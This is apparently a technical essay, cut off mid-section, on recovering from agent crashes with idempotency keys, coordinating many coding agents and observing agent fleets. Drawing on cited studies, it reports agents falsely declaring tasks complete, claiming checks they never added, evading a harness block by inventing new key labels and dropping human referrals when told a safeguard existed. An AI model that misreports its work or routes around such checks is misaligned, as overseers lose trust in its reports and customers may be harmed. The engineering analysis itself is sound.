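When an operator kills an agent, its server crashes, or a call times out, whoever resumes the work has to find out whether the last action happened. At the shop, a wrong assumption about a refund means the customer gets it twice or not at all.

### One refund and two workers

Suppose an agent decides to refund 40 euros for a returned item. The worker, which is the process that runs the agent's loop, sends a refund request to the payment service. The service pays, but the worker crashes before recording the reply. A replacement worker finds the request with no recorded result and sends it again. The customer receives 80 euros, while the shop's records show one successful refund. If this happened to one refund in 1,000, it would use up the whole error budget of a 99.9% target.

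Recording the refund as paid before sending the request avoids paying it twice, but if the worker crashes between the two steps, the records show a refund that the customer never received. The payment and the record are in separate systems, so a crash can always happen after one is updated and before the other.

A safer sequence accepts that gap and makes it harmless.

1. The worker records its intent to refund 40 euros, together with a fixed identifier for this refund.
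2. It sends the request to the payment service under that identifier.
3. When the reply arrives, it records the result and the service's transaction number.
4. A replacement that finds an intent without a result asks the service for the outcome, or sends the same request again under the same identifier.
5. If the service supports neither, and nobody can establish the outcome, the replacement parks the case for a person.

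An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service carry out the first request and answer any repeat with the original result. For a refund, the key has to identify the refund itself. A key based on the worker's attempt would change after a crash, and a key based only on the customer would block a legitimate refund next month. The service also has to claim the key and decide which request may pay the refund in one indivisible step, because the original worker may still be running slowly, and both workers' requests may arrive together.

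A retry may be unsafe even when a lookup finds no payment. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three situations that look identical to the worker. The table shows how many refunds the customer receives in each.

| What the replacement does | The payment failed for good | The payment is still in progress | The service has paid, but the lookup is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
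| Sends it again with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Parks the case | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry with a new key can succeed by luck, so Liu and colleagues score whether the evidence justified a retry separately from its outcome. They accept a retry only if a valid key protects it or the service can prove that the original request failed and can't take effect later.

Keys also expire. The simulated services in *RetryBench* guarantee to keep a key for 24 hours. If a payment service had the same limit, a refund interrupted on Friday evening and sent again on Monday could be paid twice, even with the original key.

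### What each technique guarantees

| Technique | What it does | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Saves the state of a run | A replacement can start from the saved state | Anything that happened after the save |
| Durable execution | Records each step and its result, and reassigns unfinished steps after a crash | The run continues, and recorded steps do not run again | A step that finished without a record runs again |
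| Idempotency key | Marks repeated requests as the same operation | The service acts at most once per key, for as long as it remembers the key | Services that ignore keys |
| Compensating action | Offsets an earlier action with a new one | Only what the new action itself achieves | Effects that no later action can reverse |

Checkpoints mainly prevent an interrupted task from repeating finished work. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the infrastructure company Diagrid, gives the example of a ten-step sales task that fails at step nine. Restarting from step one means paying twice for every earlier model call. It can also repeat every earlier effect, which is usually worse.

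Durable execution normally relies on a workflow engine, a program that keeps the history of each run and assigns the next step to any available worker. Jarmak suggests considering one if a crash would lose valuable work, if the run waits for outside events, or if it has irreversible effects. A job that takes 44 seconds and can safely restart from the beginning needs only a timer and a lock.

The saga pattern splits a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating action that offsets it. In an exchange, the shop might reserve a new coat, charge a 15-euro difference and book a courier. If no courier is available, the saga refunds the 15 euros and then releases the coat. A worker can crash during this cleanup too, so the refund needs its own idempotency key.

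Compensation is also unsafe while the original outcome is unknown. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this an orphaned compensation. If the 15-euro charge timed out and never went through, refunding it gives away 15 euros. The shop has to find out whether the charge went through before refunding it, or use a refund operation that does this check.

### Why nobody can promise exactly once

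Some workflow engines are advertised as providing exactly-once execution. An engine can record each result once in its own history, but it can't guarantee that a call to an outside service takes effect only once unless that service supports this, for example by discarding duplicate requests.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that when a service accepts no idempotency keys, a worker cannot guarantee both that lost requests are completed and that delayed ones are not repeated. Suppose a refund request times out. The network may have lost it, or it may be waiting in a queue and take effect later. Until it takes effect, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases. A worker that always completes lost refunds must resend the request after some time T, so it will also resend a request that is only delayed. If the delay is longer than T plus the time a payment takes to show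 up in lookups, the customer gets two refunds. A better model can't prevent this, because no evidence available when the worker resends can distinguish the two cases.

Waiting helps if the service has a stated maximum delay. When requests arrived 90 seconds late in Li's simulations, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that waited up to an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs and took 50 simulated minutes on average. When the harness attached keys automatically, 94% of runs succeeded in an average of 1.5 minutes.

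### What agents add

After a restart, a conventional program usually repeats the same request, but an agent may make a different one. If the first worker requested a refund of 40 euros, its replacement might read the same record and request 50. If the replacement uses a new idempotency key, the customer would receive 90 euros in total. If it reuses the original key, a service that follows the rules of the payment company Stripe would reject the changed amount, which at least exposes the conflict.

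The replacement should therefore reuse the recorded decision instead of asking the model again. Pathak objects that engines such as Temporal recover by replaying a workflow on the assumption that the same steps give the same results, which isn't true of a model. The usual answer is to have the engine store the output of each model call and read it back during replay. Pathak recommends saving the agent's state after each tool call, as a compromise between lost work and storage. That is too late for a refund, because a crash during the payment would lose the decision that led to it. The harness must therefore also save the decision before making the call.

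Many of an agent's actions can't be fully undone by a compensating action. An agent can't unsend an email that promises a refund, only send a correction. A supplier may already have acted on an order by the time the agent cancels it. The simplest precaution is to put such actions after all the other steps that might fail.

A resumed agent can also inherit a false record of progress. Jarmak recounts a practitioner's report of a coding agent that took over a nearly finished task list and a clean copy of the code from an attempt that had changed nothing. The new agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete, also without changing anything. The task list and the clean copy seemed to confirm each other, but both came from the same failed attempt. The harness should mark a step as done only on evidence from the system that the step changed, such as the payment service's transaction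 number or the identifier of a saved code change.

### How often recovery goes wrong

Earlier benchmarks such as *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) inject infrastructure failures, but Li points out that they don't track whether a failed write took effect. To track this, Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models on simulated services for payments, email, deployment and similar work, and compared each agent's actions against a complete ledger of effects.

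| Fault | Episodes in which the six strongest models duplicated an effect |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request took effect after the agent had moved on | 56% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% |

The models handled lost replies well because they checked whether the first request had taken effect before trying again, but they failed when checking could not determine this. In tests with four models, offering an idempotency key on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated under their original key produced a duplicate. Almost all the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key.

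Some safeguards made results worse. Automatic retries, which many client libraries perform before an error reaches the model, cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. In another case, the model was told that a safeguard would check before any action was repeated. One strong model then stopped referring doubtful cases to a person, and its duplicates on late requests rose from 50% to 71%. Agents also duplicated less when they could not look up the result (13%, compared with about 30% when they could), because they asked a person instead.

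In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the shop would have to rely on comparing payments with returns to find double refunds.

Li injected these faults, so the percentages don't show how often deployed agents duplicate effects. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines failures that arose naturally in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. AppWorld agents write short programs that make several changes. When a program fails partway, the earlier changes have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again. Trofimov and Novikov confirmed such a partial failure in 145 of 200 sampled cases and could judge the recovery in 143 of those.

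Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of recoveries did harm (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%), and none of the harm in the confirmed cases had been repaired by the end of the run. Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an effect. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A monitor that looks for repeated calls would miss much of the harm, and the one they tested caught only 41% of it across the whole sample. Some of the new mistakes may have been ordinary planning errors unrelated to the failure. More than half of the confirmed cases came from one small model in a single configuration, and only nine of the 200 sampled cases involved models from 2026, so the rate for current agents could be quite different.

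### Who should choose the key

Letting the model choose the idempotency key is risky. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, Trofimov and Novikov required the agent to label each operation. The harness blocked three attempts to repeat finished work, and each time the model got around the block by inventing a new label. They also cite *Rubicon*, an experiment with injected crashes in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

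Stronger models do better, but a prompt's wording can mislead a weaker one. Liu and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test covers four software tasks, with one decision in each.

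The harness could instead calculate a key from the content of the call. Trofimov and Novikov checked this idea against their recorded runs and found that such a key would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have matched writes that the task required in 30 cases, such as putting a product back into a cart after the agent had emptied it. If a customer at the shop returned two identical shirts a week apart, a key based on content would block the second refund.

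The shop has a better source for the key, because its own system can issue a number for each returned item before the agent gets involved, and the harness can use that number. A coding agent that improvises its sequence of changes has no such number.

### Crashing the worker on purpose

Engineers test recovery by fault injection, deliberately causing a failure and observing what happens. Jarmak names five points at which to kill the worker, which are applied here to the refund.

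| When the worker dies | State of the refund | What the replacement should do |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending the request | Unpaid | Send it under the recorded key |
| After sending it, before the service pays | Unpaid, but the service may still pay | Send it again under the same key |
| After the service pays, before the reply arrives | Paid | Send it again and receive the original result |
| After the reply arrives, before the worker records it | Paid | Send it again and receive the original result |
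| After the worker records the result | Paid and recorded | Continue without sending anything |

In the first four cases, the replacement finds an intent without a result. It can't tell these cases apart, so a single rule has to be right for all of them. A test that kills the worker only between steps would never exercise the difficult cases.

Jarmak adds several precautions. The tester must confirm that the worker died at the intended point, and the test equipment must not give the replacement worker any information that it would lack in production. The tester should also run a deliberately naive version that starts again from the beginning. If the worker dies after the service has paid and this version doesn't duplicate the payment, the test is faulty.

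In a local demonstration, Jarmak killed a naive worker after it asked a code host to merge a change but before it recorded the merge. Its replacement requested the merge again and reported success. A guarded version, killed at the same point, requested the merge only once, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. Although the guarded result looks worse on a dashboard, it is more accurate because the system had no record of whether the merge had happened.

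In a separate trial, a recovered run passed all 13 of Jarmak's checks, and its output exactly matched that of an uninterrupted run. The trial covered only one kill at one point in one configuration. Jarmak also planned a comparison of workflow engines but did not run it. A recovery procedure that fails one time in ten would pass a single trial 90% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten would take 29 successful recoveries in a row at each kill point.

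### The verdict on recovery

Recovery is a mature practice in conventional distributed systems when the outside service supports idempotency keys. Engineers can state what the service promises and for how long, the service enforces it, and testers can check recovery by killing a worker at each point. Outside researchers have also measured recovery directly. In a study described by Jarmak, Vogel and colleagues repeatedly killed parts of three widely used data-streaming systems and found that the effect of a failure varied from one kill to the next. Netflix reports that the share of its cloud deployments that failed because of temporary faults fell from about 4% to 0.0001% after it adopted a workflow engine, but it also changed several other things at the time, and nobody has audited the figures.

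Recovery is partly solved in agent frameworks. In the safest arrangement, the harness stores the decision and sends it under its own key. This approach is close to mature, but Li tested keys only on simulated services. Evidence from live systems comes from their owners. Jarmak cites a team at the grocery company Instacart whose agents complete about 25,000 diagnostic runs a month with 99.9% success, including runs that a second worker takes over, but these runs are short, bounded tasks.

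Most tools also give agents too little information to recover safely. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to services. The standard lets tools include a hint that repeating a call is harmless, but it can't fully express the guarantees that safe recovery needs. None of the six agent runtimes they compared covers all eight kinds of failure they catalogued.

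Recovery by an agent that rewrites its plan after a failure remains an open problem, because an idempotency key can stop a repeated action but not a new, wrong one. By contrast, Li's proof rules out exactly-once payment by any agent or harness through a service with no keys and no stated maximum delay. The shop can avoid this by choosing a payment provider that accepts keys.

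## Coordinating several agents

The shop's 20 coding agents change the same code at the same time, and any of them can spoil the others' work. Two agents may write to the same file, task record or database, so that one change overwrites the other. Engineers had good remedies for this problem of shared state, such as locks, long before language models. Locks can't prevent problems of shared understanding, where two agents make changes that merge cleanly but assume different things about what the software should do.

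### How often agents collide

Suppose the shop's code has 1,000 files and each of the 20 agents changes 10 of them at random. The chance that two particular agents have no file in common is 990/1000 × 989/999 × … × 981/991, or about 90.4%. There are 190 pairs of agents, so about 18 pairs will overlap, and each agent has an 85% chance of sharing a file with at least one other. With 40 agents, about 75 pairs would overlap, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

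Real changes also cluster in certain files. If half of each agent's changes fall on the same 50 busy files, such as the payment code and the settings, about 83 of the 190 pairs of agents will overlap instead of 18.

A scheduler can reduce collisions by comparing planned changes before starting work. In one of Jarmak's projects, six tasks looked ready to run together until a check found that four of them touched the same file and its test. The scheduler ran three tasks in parallel and the other three one after another. Jarmak did not keep the logs, so the case illustrates the method but can't be used to measure its benefit.

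Comparing the lists of files each agent edits doesn't reveal every collision. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to it in a different file, the two changes can merge without a conflict and the program fails. Agents can also interfere with each other by changing a shared database's structure, test data or test environment.

### Sharing the code

A good design for coordinating many coding agents has a ledger, a scheduler, workers and a gate. The ledger is a durable list of tasks, with the owner, status and prerequisites of each. The scheduler assigns a task once its prerequisites have succeeded and no running task conflicts with it. Each worker edits its own copy of the code, and the gate tests the finished change before merging it. In Jarmak's version, the ledger never marks a task complete solely because a worker reports that it is.

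Several remedies for shared state fit into this design.

| Remedy | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | One agent holds a file or task while the others wait | A crashed agent can hold it forever |
| Lease | The lock expires unless its holder renews it | A slow holder can still write after it expires |
| Optimistic concurrency | Everyone works at once, and a write fails if the data has changed since the writer read it | Someone has to redo the rejected work |
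| Separate worktrees | Each agent edits its own copy of the files, linked to one shared history | Conflicts appear later, at the merge |
| Merge queue | The gate tests each change together with all the changes ahead of it, then merges them in order | Faults that the tests miss |

Optimistic concurrency is efficient when collisions are rare. If the 20 agents all start from the same version of the code and finish one after another, a repository that rejects any change to a file someone else has since changed will reject about 11 of their first attempts. Git, the usual tool for tracking code changes, compares lines instead of whole files, so it would reject fewer. When an agent has spent an hour on a change, a rejection can still waste a lot of work, and a scheduler that avoids running overlapping tasks at the same time will save much of it.

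A merge queue catches the renamed function because the second change fails its tests when the queue combines it with the first. The queue can also become a bottleneck. If the tests take 30 minutes and the queue tests one change at a time, it can merge at most 48 changes a day. Testing several combinations in parallel is faster, but when one change fails, the queue has to retest those behind it.

### Why a lease does not stop a stale worker

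A lease lets the scheduler recover a task from a crashed worker, but it does not guarantee that only one worker will write. The following sequence shows how more than one worker can write.

1. The scheduler gives agent A the task of changing the shop's return period, with a ten-minute lease and ownership number 41.
2. A finishes the change and confirms that its lease is still valid. Its machine then freezes.
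3. The lease expires. The scheduler can't tell a frozen worker from a dead one, so it gives the task to agent B under ownership number 42.
4. B finishes its version, and the repository accepts it.
5. A's machine resumes. A has already checked its lease, so it writes its old version over B's.

A second check just before writing would narrow this gap but not close it, because the machine could freeze after that check too. The write could also leave A's machine on time and arrive late.

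The remedy is to check ownership where the change takes effect. Every write carries the worker's ownership number, and the repository, or a gateway in front of it, rejects any write whose number isn't current. At step 5, it would reject A's write because the task's current number is 42. It has to compare the numbers and make the change in one indivisible step, just as a spending gateway has to check and reserve money together. Jarmak calls the number an ownership epoch and traces the idea to Chubby, a lock service that Google described in 2006.

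The repository must receive the new number as soon as the scheduler reassigns the task. If it stored only the highest number received with a write, A could still write before B's first attempt arrived. The record of current owners must also survive a worker's crash, and Jarmak notes that a single durable database is enough for a modest fleet. B can submit its change with a current number, but the change must still pass the tests before it is merged.

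Git alone gives partial protection, since it normally refuses an agent's update if the branch has new commits that the agent doesn't have. But the agent can then merge its old version into the new one and try again, or force the update if its permissions allow that. Outside services usually can't check ownership numbers, so refunds still need idempotency keys.

A tester can reproduce the sequence by freezing a worker until its lease expires, letting the replacement finish, and then waking the first worker. Jarmak describes a broader test in which Sun and colleagues gave cluster-management programs an outdated view of their clusters and compared the results with undisturbed runs. They found bugs in mature software, so the shop should test its own scheduler in the same way.

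### Two agents on one codebase

An agent cannot learn from any of these controls what the other agents are trying to achieve. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 652 pairs of features drawn from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each received one feature from a pair and worked in separate containers. They could message each other at any time but could not see each other's code. The researchers then merged the two changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

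The features in each pair were compatible, since the researchers had written a joint solution that passed all the tests. Even so, pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent running the same model. Across all five models tested, pairs of agents did about 30% worse than single agents on average.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If agents succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, three would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual results were worse, which suggests that coordination itself became harder, although 46 tasks from three groups are a small sample.

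Messages helped the agents avoid merge conflicts but did not significantly raise their success rate, even though some models spent up to 20% of their steps sending them. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. They had agreed on who would edit which lines, but not always on what the code should do. At the shop, two agents could edit separate parts of the payment code and still fail because one records refunds in euros and the other in cents.

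Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other acted as though that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In one case, an agent reported adding a check at particular lines, but the merged code did not contain it. In the remaining 26%, the agents communicated poorly, for example by leaving another agent's question unanswered.

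Part of this difficulty came from the experiment's design. The agents had to accept claims about code they could not open, and a harness that showed them each other's changes might have prevented some failures. The researchers used one harness and did not compare ways of organizing the work. Their result therefore describes how agents cooperate when they can rely only on messages, and the success rates are for models from 2025.

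### Failures in organized teams

More organized teams also fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents and sorted the failures into 14 types. Flaws in system design accounted for 44.2% of the failures they labelled, poor alignment between agents for 32.3%, and inadequate checking for 23.5%. For example, a team could repeat steps it had already taken, ignore an agent's contribution or approve a wrong result.

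These percentages are shares of the failures, not a measure of how often teams fail. The models are now old, and the frameworks ran benchmark tasks rather than live services. The taxonomy also fits some teams better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that it was based on systems with a shared workspace and a central coordinator. Agents that keep private records and work for different owners have other problems. For example, if the shop's refund agent negotiated with a courier company's agent, withholding a fact could be loyal to one owner but a failure for the other.

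Mistakes in checking remain common with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that diagnose faults.

| Model | Failed runs with a mistaken check | Successful runs with a mistaken check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Some of this association is to be expected, because an agent that hands over a wrong answer has often approved it first. But the figures are another reason to leave the final decision to a gate that runs its own tests.

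### When a team beats one agent

A team of agents can look better than a single agent only because it uses more computing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

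The four team arrangements were separate workers whose answers the system combined without comparing them, a central planner with workers, peers that debated, and a central planner with workers that could also message each other. The table shows average success rates and the relative change from a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
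|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, central planner | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, peers | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, peers | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, separate workers | +1.7% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1%, planner plus peer messages | −2.1% | −15% |
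| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, planner plus peer messages | −39.1% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess its operations, after which a planner can combine their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft does not divide this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, even though every agent could access both instantly, and used up its budget on messages.

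Choosing the best of four arrangements after seeing the results makes the teams look better than they are. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean little anyway, because each combination ran only 20 tasks there, so its success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Across all the benchmarks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

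Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, but their results include exceptions. Agents working as peers did slightly better than a single agent on Workbench, where the single agent was well above that threshold, and agents under a central planner did much worse on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent was below it. The paper emphasizes the statistical term behind the threshold, but that term falls short of the usual significance level after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers treat it as a directional pattern because they have only six benchmarks. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems a better guide to whether extra agents will help than the 45% figure.

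Other comparisons mostly favour the simpler system. *ToMAS* (2026), reviewing earlier work, concludes that a simple baseline generally performs better at equal cost. Jarmak describes an experiment in which an agent that could search text by meaning (semantic search) answered 65.2% of questions about a codebase. A planner that sent subagents to search answered 46.2% and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. Information lost between the planner and its subagents caused 41.8% of that system's failures.

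For the shop, this suggests giving each coding agent a whole task wherever possible. Twenty agents fixing 20 unrelated bugs still have to deal with shared state, but they need little shared understanding and finish sooner than one agent working through the list. If the owners want a team for one task, they should compare it with a single agent on the same work and check that the team actually divides the work. Jarmak gave agents the ability to start subagents, and they started none in about 200 trials.

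### How errors spread

How a team of agents is arranged determines which agents receive a mistaken claim and which have a chance to reject it. The last column gives average success across Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks.

| Arrangement | Where an error goes | What can stop it | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Into the agent's own later steps | The agent's checks or the gate | 46.6% |
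| Separate workers | Straight into the joined result | The gate | 37.0% |
| Pipeline, with a fixed order of stages | Into every later stage | A stage that can send work back | Not tested |
| Central planner with workers | To the planner, which may pass it to everyone | A planner that checks the original evidence | 46.3% |
| Peers | From one agent to another through discussion | An agent that keeps a justified objection | 47.7% |

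*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) works out the simplest case, in which each of n workers independently gets its part wrong with probability p and one uncorrected error spoils the result. Without checks, the result fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. If a planner catches a share d of the errors, the probability falls to 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. With five workers and a 5% error rate, the result fails 22.6% of the time without checks and 6.1% of the time with a planner that catches three-quarters of the errors. A single unchecked agent doing all five parts at the same error rate would also fail 22.6% of the time, so the improvement comes from checking, not from dividing the work.

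Kim and colleagues report much larger numbers, with errors amplified 17.2 times among separate workers, 7.8 times among peers and 4.4 times under a central planner. They calculated these factors from the tokens in the traces to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. They estimate that the number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The ranking may still be informative, but the amplification factors did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

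A central planner can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a false claim as an infection that agents catch from each other at rate β and recover from at rate δ. The claim spreads at first if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ, where A is the matrix of which agents receive messages from which, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly they are connected. In the experiments, errors reached the whole team quickly when messages went through a central agent, and more slowly when the team was decentralized.

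This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' ranking if the two central agents behaved differently. A planner that checks workers' claims against the evidence keeps an error from spreading, but one that repeats claims unchecked can pass an error to every worker at once. Jarmak also concludes that whether errors spread depends on what the planner checks and what it broadcasts. The shop's planner should therefore receive the test output as well as a worker's summary of it.

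Discussion among agents can also introduce errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasting cases. In one, criticism by peers suppressed a correct minority view. In another, a pipeline turned thin evidence into a confident forecast, and in the third, agents seeking consensus settled near a midpoint. These single cases illustrate possible failures but don't show how common they are. Voting can also discard a correct answer. Jarmak cites an experiment in which at least one agent had the correct answer up to 32.3 percentage points more often than the group chose it.

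Letting agents send work back seems to help. In tests by Jia and colleagues that Jarmak reviews, teams of agents with feedback loops neutralized more than 40% of the injected faults that made a simple pipeline collapse. The faults were artificial and the tests covered only three systems, so the shop would need to inject faults into its own setup, for example by giving one agent a false test result and tracking where it goes.

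### Whether better models will remove the problem

There is reason to expect better models to coordinate better. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Gemini-3-Flash was the most accurate of the three models and had the fewest failures of most kinds. Khatua and colleagues saw agents in some successful runs divide roles, reserve particular lines and negotiate a plan without being told to. Such behaviour was rare, but training could make it more common. Better models may also make many teams unnecessary, because a single agent could do the whole task.

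Cemri and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organization. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) bases its design on this argument. Cemri and colleagues raised one system's success rate by 9.4% by changing its workflow but not its model. Jarmak reports a similar result in diagnosing cloud failures. The main kinds of failure persisted in stronger models, but a richer format for messages between agents reduced communication failures by up to 15 percentage points.

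Agents that share state need external controls, however capable their models are, just as people who understand each other well still need merge queues. For example, a frozen worker can't detect that its lease has expired, so something outside it has to refuse the write.

The evidence suggests that failures of shared understanding have both causes. In the largest group of failures in *CooperBench*, an agent had the information it needed but did not use it, which a better model might correct. But the system can catch a broken promise whether or not models improve. For example, before two of the shop's agents start work, they could agree on the name of the refund function, its inputs and a test that requires the amount in cents. The gate could then run that test on both changes. Khatua and colleagues recommend agreements of this kind, which one agent can check without trusting the other's account.

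Kim and colleagues varied both the model and how the agents were arranged. Stronger models did better in every arrangement, but teams did not improve more than single agents. This is some evidence that better models will not automatically close the gap between a team and a single agent. A more direct test would run *CooperBench* with old and new models, each with and without access to the other agent's changes.

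### The verdict on coordination

Methods for controlling shared state are mature for ordinary programs. Engineers can guarantee that only the current owner of a task can write to a protected target, and that every merged change has passed its tests together with the changes before it. The repository or gateway enforces both rules, and a tester can check the first by waking a stale worker to see whether its writes are rejected. Distributed systems have relied on such mechanisms for decades.

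Control of shared state is partly solved for agents. The same checks work regardless of who sends the write, but nobody outside the teams that build these systems has published measurements of how well the checks work with many agents. Jarmak also found no controlled evidence that a scheduler that revises its task list during the work does better on code than a well-designed fixed schedule.

Shared understanding among agents remains an open problem. A gate can enforce an agreement that engineers have turned into a test, but no mechanism guarantees that agents will divide a task sensibly, pass on its purpose or notice each other's mistakes. Until someone can guarantee this, the safest team is one whose agents rarely need to understand each other's work. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) also lists errors that cascade from one agent to others as an unsolved research problem.

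## Observing a fleet of agents

An organization that runs a fleet, meaning many agents at the same time, has to notice when their work goes wrong. Observability means recording enough about running software to work out what it did and why. Monitoring tools built for ordinary services already record an agent's speed, errors and cost. They do much less to show whether, for example, a refund it issued was correct, and the organization can't read every run to find out.

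### From one step to an operator's decision

Suppose the refund agent looks up an order. The data about that step passes through seven stages before an operator acts on it.

1. Instrument: code around the tool call notes when the call starts and ends and whether it fails.
2. Record: that code writes a span, which is the record of one operation. A run's spans together form its trace.
3. Join: the monitoring system connects the agent's spans with those of the order database, the payment service and any other agent involved.
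4. Sample: the system keeps some traces and discards the rest.
5. Score: a program, a model or a person judges whether the result was right.
6. Alert: a rule notifies the operator when a measure crosses its limit.
7. Diagnose: the operator works out which step caused the trouble.

Existing monitoring handles the first four stages for ordinary services, along with alerts about speed, errors and cost. Most of the new difficulty is in scoring and diagnosis, although agents also make traces harder to join.

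Each span carries an identifier for the whole trace and another for the operation that started it, so that the spans can be joined. When the agent calls the payment service, the harness sends both identifiers with the request, and the service attaches its own spans to the same tree. The tree breaks if any program drops the identifiers, which can easily happen when one agent leaves a task in a ledger and another picks it up an hour later. The shop can then match the pieces by another shared number, such as the one it issues for each returned item. Some products now do part of this work. According to IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*, the monitoring company Honeycomb has added a view that puts several agents' traces on one timeline.

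Instrumenting every agent framework separately takes a lot of engineering time. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has been testing whether agents can do much of this work. Its *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes agents that inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the instrumentation. A separate tool checks the data that the instrumentation produces, and engineers review the plan and the code.

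Recording at a gateway avoids most of that work. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product, still in preview, that records every model or tool call passing through it, including the identity used and whether a policy denied the call. The only change an agent needs is to send its calls to the gateway. But a gateway can't record what the harness does between calls, or any call that goes around it. Model providers can supply some of the missing information. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta of trace export in October 2026.

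### What the common format covers

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give each piece of data an agreed name, so one dashboard can read traces from different frameworks. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations such as creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool, and lists the fields for each.

| What an operator wants to know | What the conventions provide |
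|---|---|
| Which agent, version and model ran | Fields for each, if the application supplies them |
| How many tokens the run used | Recommended fields, with cached tokens counted separately |
| What error ended an operation | A required field whenever there is an error |
| What the customer wrote | A field that stays empty unless the owner turns it on |
| Whether the result was right | An event for storing a score, but no way of producing one |
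| Who owns the agent | No field among those for creating an agent |

The conventions are still unfinished. In May 2026 they had "Development" status and no public timetable for a stable version, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The project moved them to a separate repository in June, and Wang (2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*) reports that this repository had no official release by 21 August. On 8 October, Fngi (2026, *Day 29｜展望*) still described the conventions as unstable, and judged those for single model calls to be much further along than those for agents working together.

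An unstable format can hide failures. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's format renamed the field that holds the model provider, but OpenTelemetry advises existing tools not to switch by default, so both names are in use. Fngi warns that a dashboard that filters on the old name will silently omit agents that use the new one. If half of the shop's coding agents upgraded overnight, the dashboard might show only half of their failures. Fngi recommends translating all names into one form before storage and checking regularly that the dashboard still covers every agent.

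### Success codes and wrong refunds

Sentry's *AI agent observability* describes a request that returned status 200, the code for success, in 4.2 seconds. Every service did what the agent asked, but on the third of its five model calls, the agent chose the wrong tool. That tool returned outdated information, which the model then summarized accurately.

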